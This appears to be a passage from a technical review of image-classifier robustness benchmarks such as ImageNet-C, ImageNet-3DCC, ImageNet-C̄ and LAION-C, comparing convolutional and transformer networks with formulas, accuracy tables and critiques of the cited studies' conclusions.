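ImageNet-C's motion blur smears the whole picture by the same amount, but when a real camera moves, nearby objects smear more than distant ones. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) created 20 corruptions, most of which account for the scene's geometry. ImageNet doesn't record distances, so they used a neural network to estimate them for ImageNet-3DCC. Where a corruption has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they set its severity so that the damaged images are equally similar to the originals in both benchmarks.

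Fog shows how the method works. If $R(x)$ is the clean image at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ the distance to the object there, and $A$ the light scattered by the fog, the foggy image is

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)} .$$

With $\beta=0.5$, an object one unit away keeps 61% of its contrast and an object four units away keeps 14%. Because the loss of contrast varies across the image, re-estimating normalization statistics may help less with this fog than with ImageNet-C's contrast corruption.

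In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) used six of these corruptions to compare CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They plotted accuracy on corrupted images against clean accuracy and fitted one line to the convolutional networks and another to the transformers. The line for convolutional networks was steeper, especially at high severity, and they concluded that convolutional networks are more robust.

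A steeper line doesn't establish that, because it means only that accuracy on corrupted images rises faster as clean accuracy improves, and it can still lie below the other line over part of its range. Where Tu and colleagues give exact scores for matched training data, the difference is small. After training on the same two billion LAION images, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 both averaged 64% accuracy over ImageNet and six related test sets. At severity 5, ConvNeXt-B had 35% accuracy and ViT-B/16 had 34%. The choice of training images mattered much more. ViT-B/16 reached 40% when trained on two billion images selected by a filtering network.

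### Corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C

A network can do well on ImageNet-C because its training augmentation happens to resemble the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built ImageNet-C̄ to check for this. They described each corruption $t$ by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer $\hat f$ of a trained network:

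$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big].$$

Two corruptions are similar if these average changes are close. From 30 new corruptions, Mintun and colleagues kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They also required the new set to be about as hard as ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary augmentation.

Some gains from data augmentation nearly vanished on the new set, ImageNet-C̄. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square regions of the training images, lowered ResNet-50's mean corrupted error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on ImageNet-C̄. AugMix's gain shrank less, from 8.9 points to 5.3.

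Mintun and colleagues also tested released networks with other designs. The table gives mean corrupted error in per cent.

| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (convolutional) | 55.7 | 53.4 |
| ResNeSt-50 (convolutional) | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| ViT-S | 44.5 | 41.1 |

ViT-S's lead over ResNet-50 grows from 13.6 to 16.6 points, so it doesn't depend on the particular corruptions in ImageNet-C. But ResNeSt-50, an updated ResNet, has almost the same lead on both sets. Each group trained its network with its own recipe, so the table doesn't separate the effects of design and training. Still, the results give some reason to think that modern networks' advantage, whatever its source, carries over to unfamiliar corruptions.

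This problem affects Wang and colleagues' comparisons less than comparisons of augmentation methods. They trained the small networks with a single recipe, so any resemblance between that recipe and ImageNet-C was the same for all of them. Some designs could still benefit more from that resemblance than others, and only a test on dissimilar corruptions would show whether they do.

### Why ImageNet-C may be too familiar to web-trained models

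Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests how web-trained models handle unfamiliar corruptions, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. They found such pictures by searching LAION for the names of the corruptions. They also measured the distance between the feature distributions of test images and LAION images (FID), which was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for their new benchmark, LAION-C. Web-trained models have similar scores near the top of the range on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but their scores vary widely on LAION-C.

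The examples from the web are convincing, but the other two arguments are weaker. Part of both distances must come from the photographs themselves, which are from ImageNet, not LAION. The new benchmark was bound to be hard, because Li and colleagues tuned its distortions until either people or a ViT-B did no better than chance at the highest severity. None of this affects networks trained only on ImageNet, for which ImageNet-C remains mostly unfamiliar.

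LAION-C has six artificial distortions at five severities, and models choose among 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". The "mosaic" distortion rebuilds the image from tiny pictures with matching colours. "Vertical lines" redraws the image in short coloured strokes, and "glitched" shifts strips of the image and its colour channels sideways. "Geometric shapes" and "stickers" cover most of the object, and "luminance checkerboard" brightens and darkens alternate squares.

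The next table shows two pairs of networks that were pretrained on LAION with CLIP's method and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the clean row covers the usual 1,000 classes.

| Test | ViT-H/14 | ConvNeXt-XXL | ViT-B/32 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 88.6 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 87.6 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 53.0 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 53.4 | 35.2 | 43.8 |
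| Glitched | 69.8 | 71.8 | 35.8 | 44.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 77.4 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 52.2 | 37.6 | 50.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 23.2 |
| Average of the six | 57.3 | 54.8 | 36.4 | 42.3 |

The large pair is more informative because its two networks are equally accurate on clean images. The transformer is 2.5 points better on average. It leads by more than 10 points on the checkerboard and on geometric shapes, but trails ConvNeXt by almost 8 on mosaics. In the smaller pair, ConvNeXt leads on everything, including geometric shapes by nearly 13 points. However, it is also more accurate on clean images, and ViT-B/32's coarse patches may put the transformer at a disadvantage.

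Li and colleagues suggest that self-attention and patches help transformers with the checkerboard by letting them handle light and dark regions separately. The smaller pair doesn't fit this explanation, since its two scores are practically the same. Two transformers can also differ by about as much as the large pair does. ViT-L/14, trained on OpenAI's data, scored 98.6% on the checkerboard, 10.4 points more than ViT-H/14.

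Model rankings on ImageNet-C and LAION-C are related but far from identical. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is 0.66. If there are no ties, about 83% of model pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks. A design that does slightly better than another on ImageNet-C could easily do worse on LAION-C.

### Does help with noise carry over to blur and weather?

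Even within ImageNet-C, very different improvements can produce similar averages. Lowering error by 5 points on each of the three noise types, with no other change, lowers the mean by 1 point. Lowering error by 4 points on each of the four weather types instead lowers the mean by about the same amount. The first design would suit a camera that works in the dark, while the second would suit a camera on a foggy road.

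The few scores for individual corruption types suggest that gains on noise don't reliably extend to other corruptions. Guo and colleagues' changes to attention and Finder and colleagues' wavelet layer helped with noise but hardly affected defocus blur. The VGG16 without normalization improved on noise but got worse on fog and contrast. The ResNets to which d'Ascoli and colleagues added attention improved most on low contrast, weather and blur.

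A plausible reason is that the corruptions need different remedies, since averaging over pixels can't restore what blur or fog has removed. Wang and colleagues' averages for patch stems, larger kernels and fewer layers don't show which corruptions these changes help with most.

### Effects not yet tested elsewhere

The next table lists where researchers are known to have tested each change on its own. A dash means no such test is known.

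| Change | More than one network size | Pretraining on a larger collection | Corruptions outside ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patch stem in a convolutional network | – | – | – |
| One activation and one normalization layer per block | – | – | – |
| Larger kernels | two sizes, using the wavelet layer | RepLKNet, with a doubtful control | occlusion, with the same doubtful control |
| Group instead of batch normalization | three ResNets | – | – |
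| Average pooling in the stem | three ResNets, on small datasets | – | Gaussian noise only |
| Self-attention in the last two stages | four sizes | ImageNet-21K | – |
| Convolution in a transformer's feed-forward network | – | – | – |

The patch stem has the largest measured effect of the three changes in the Robust-ResNets, but its row in the table is empty. Anyone could run Wang and colleagues' released networks on ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC, but measuring the stem's effect alone in a larger network would require training that network with and without it.
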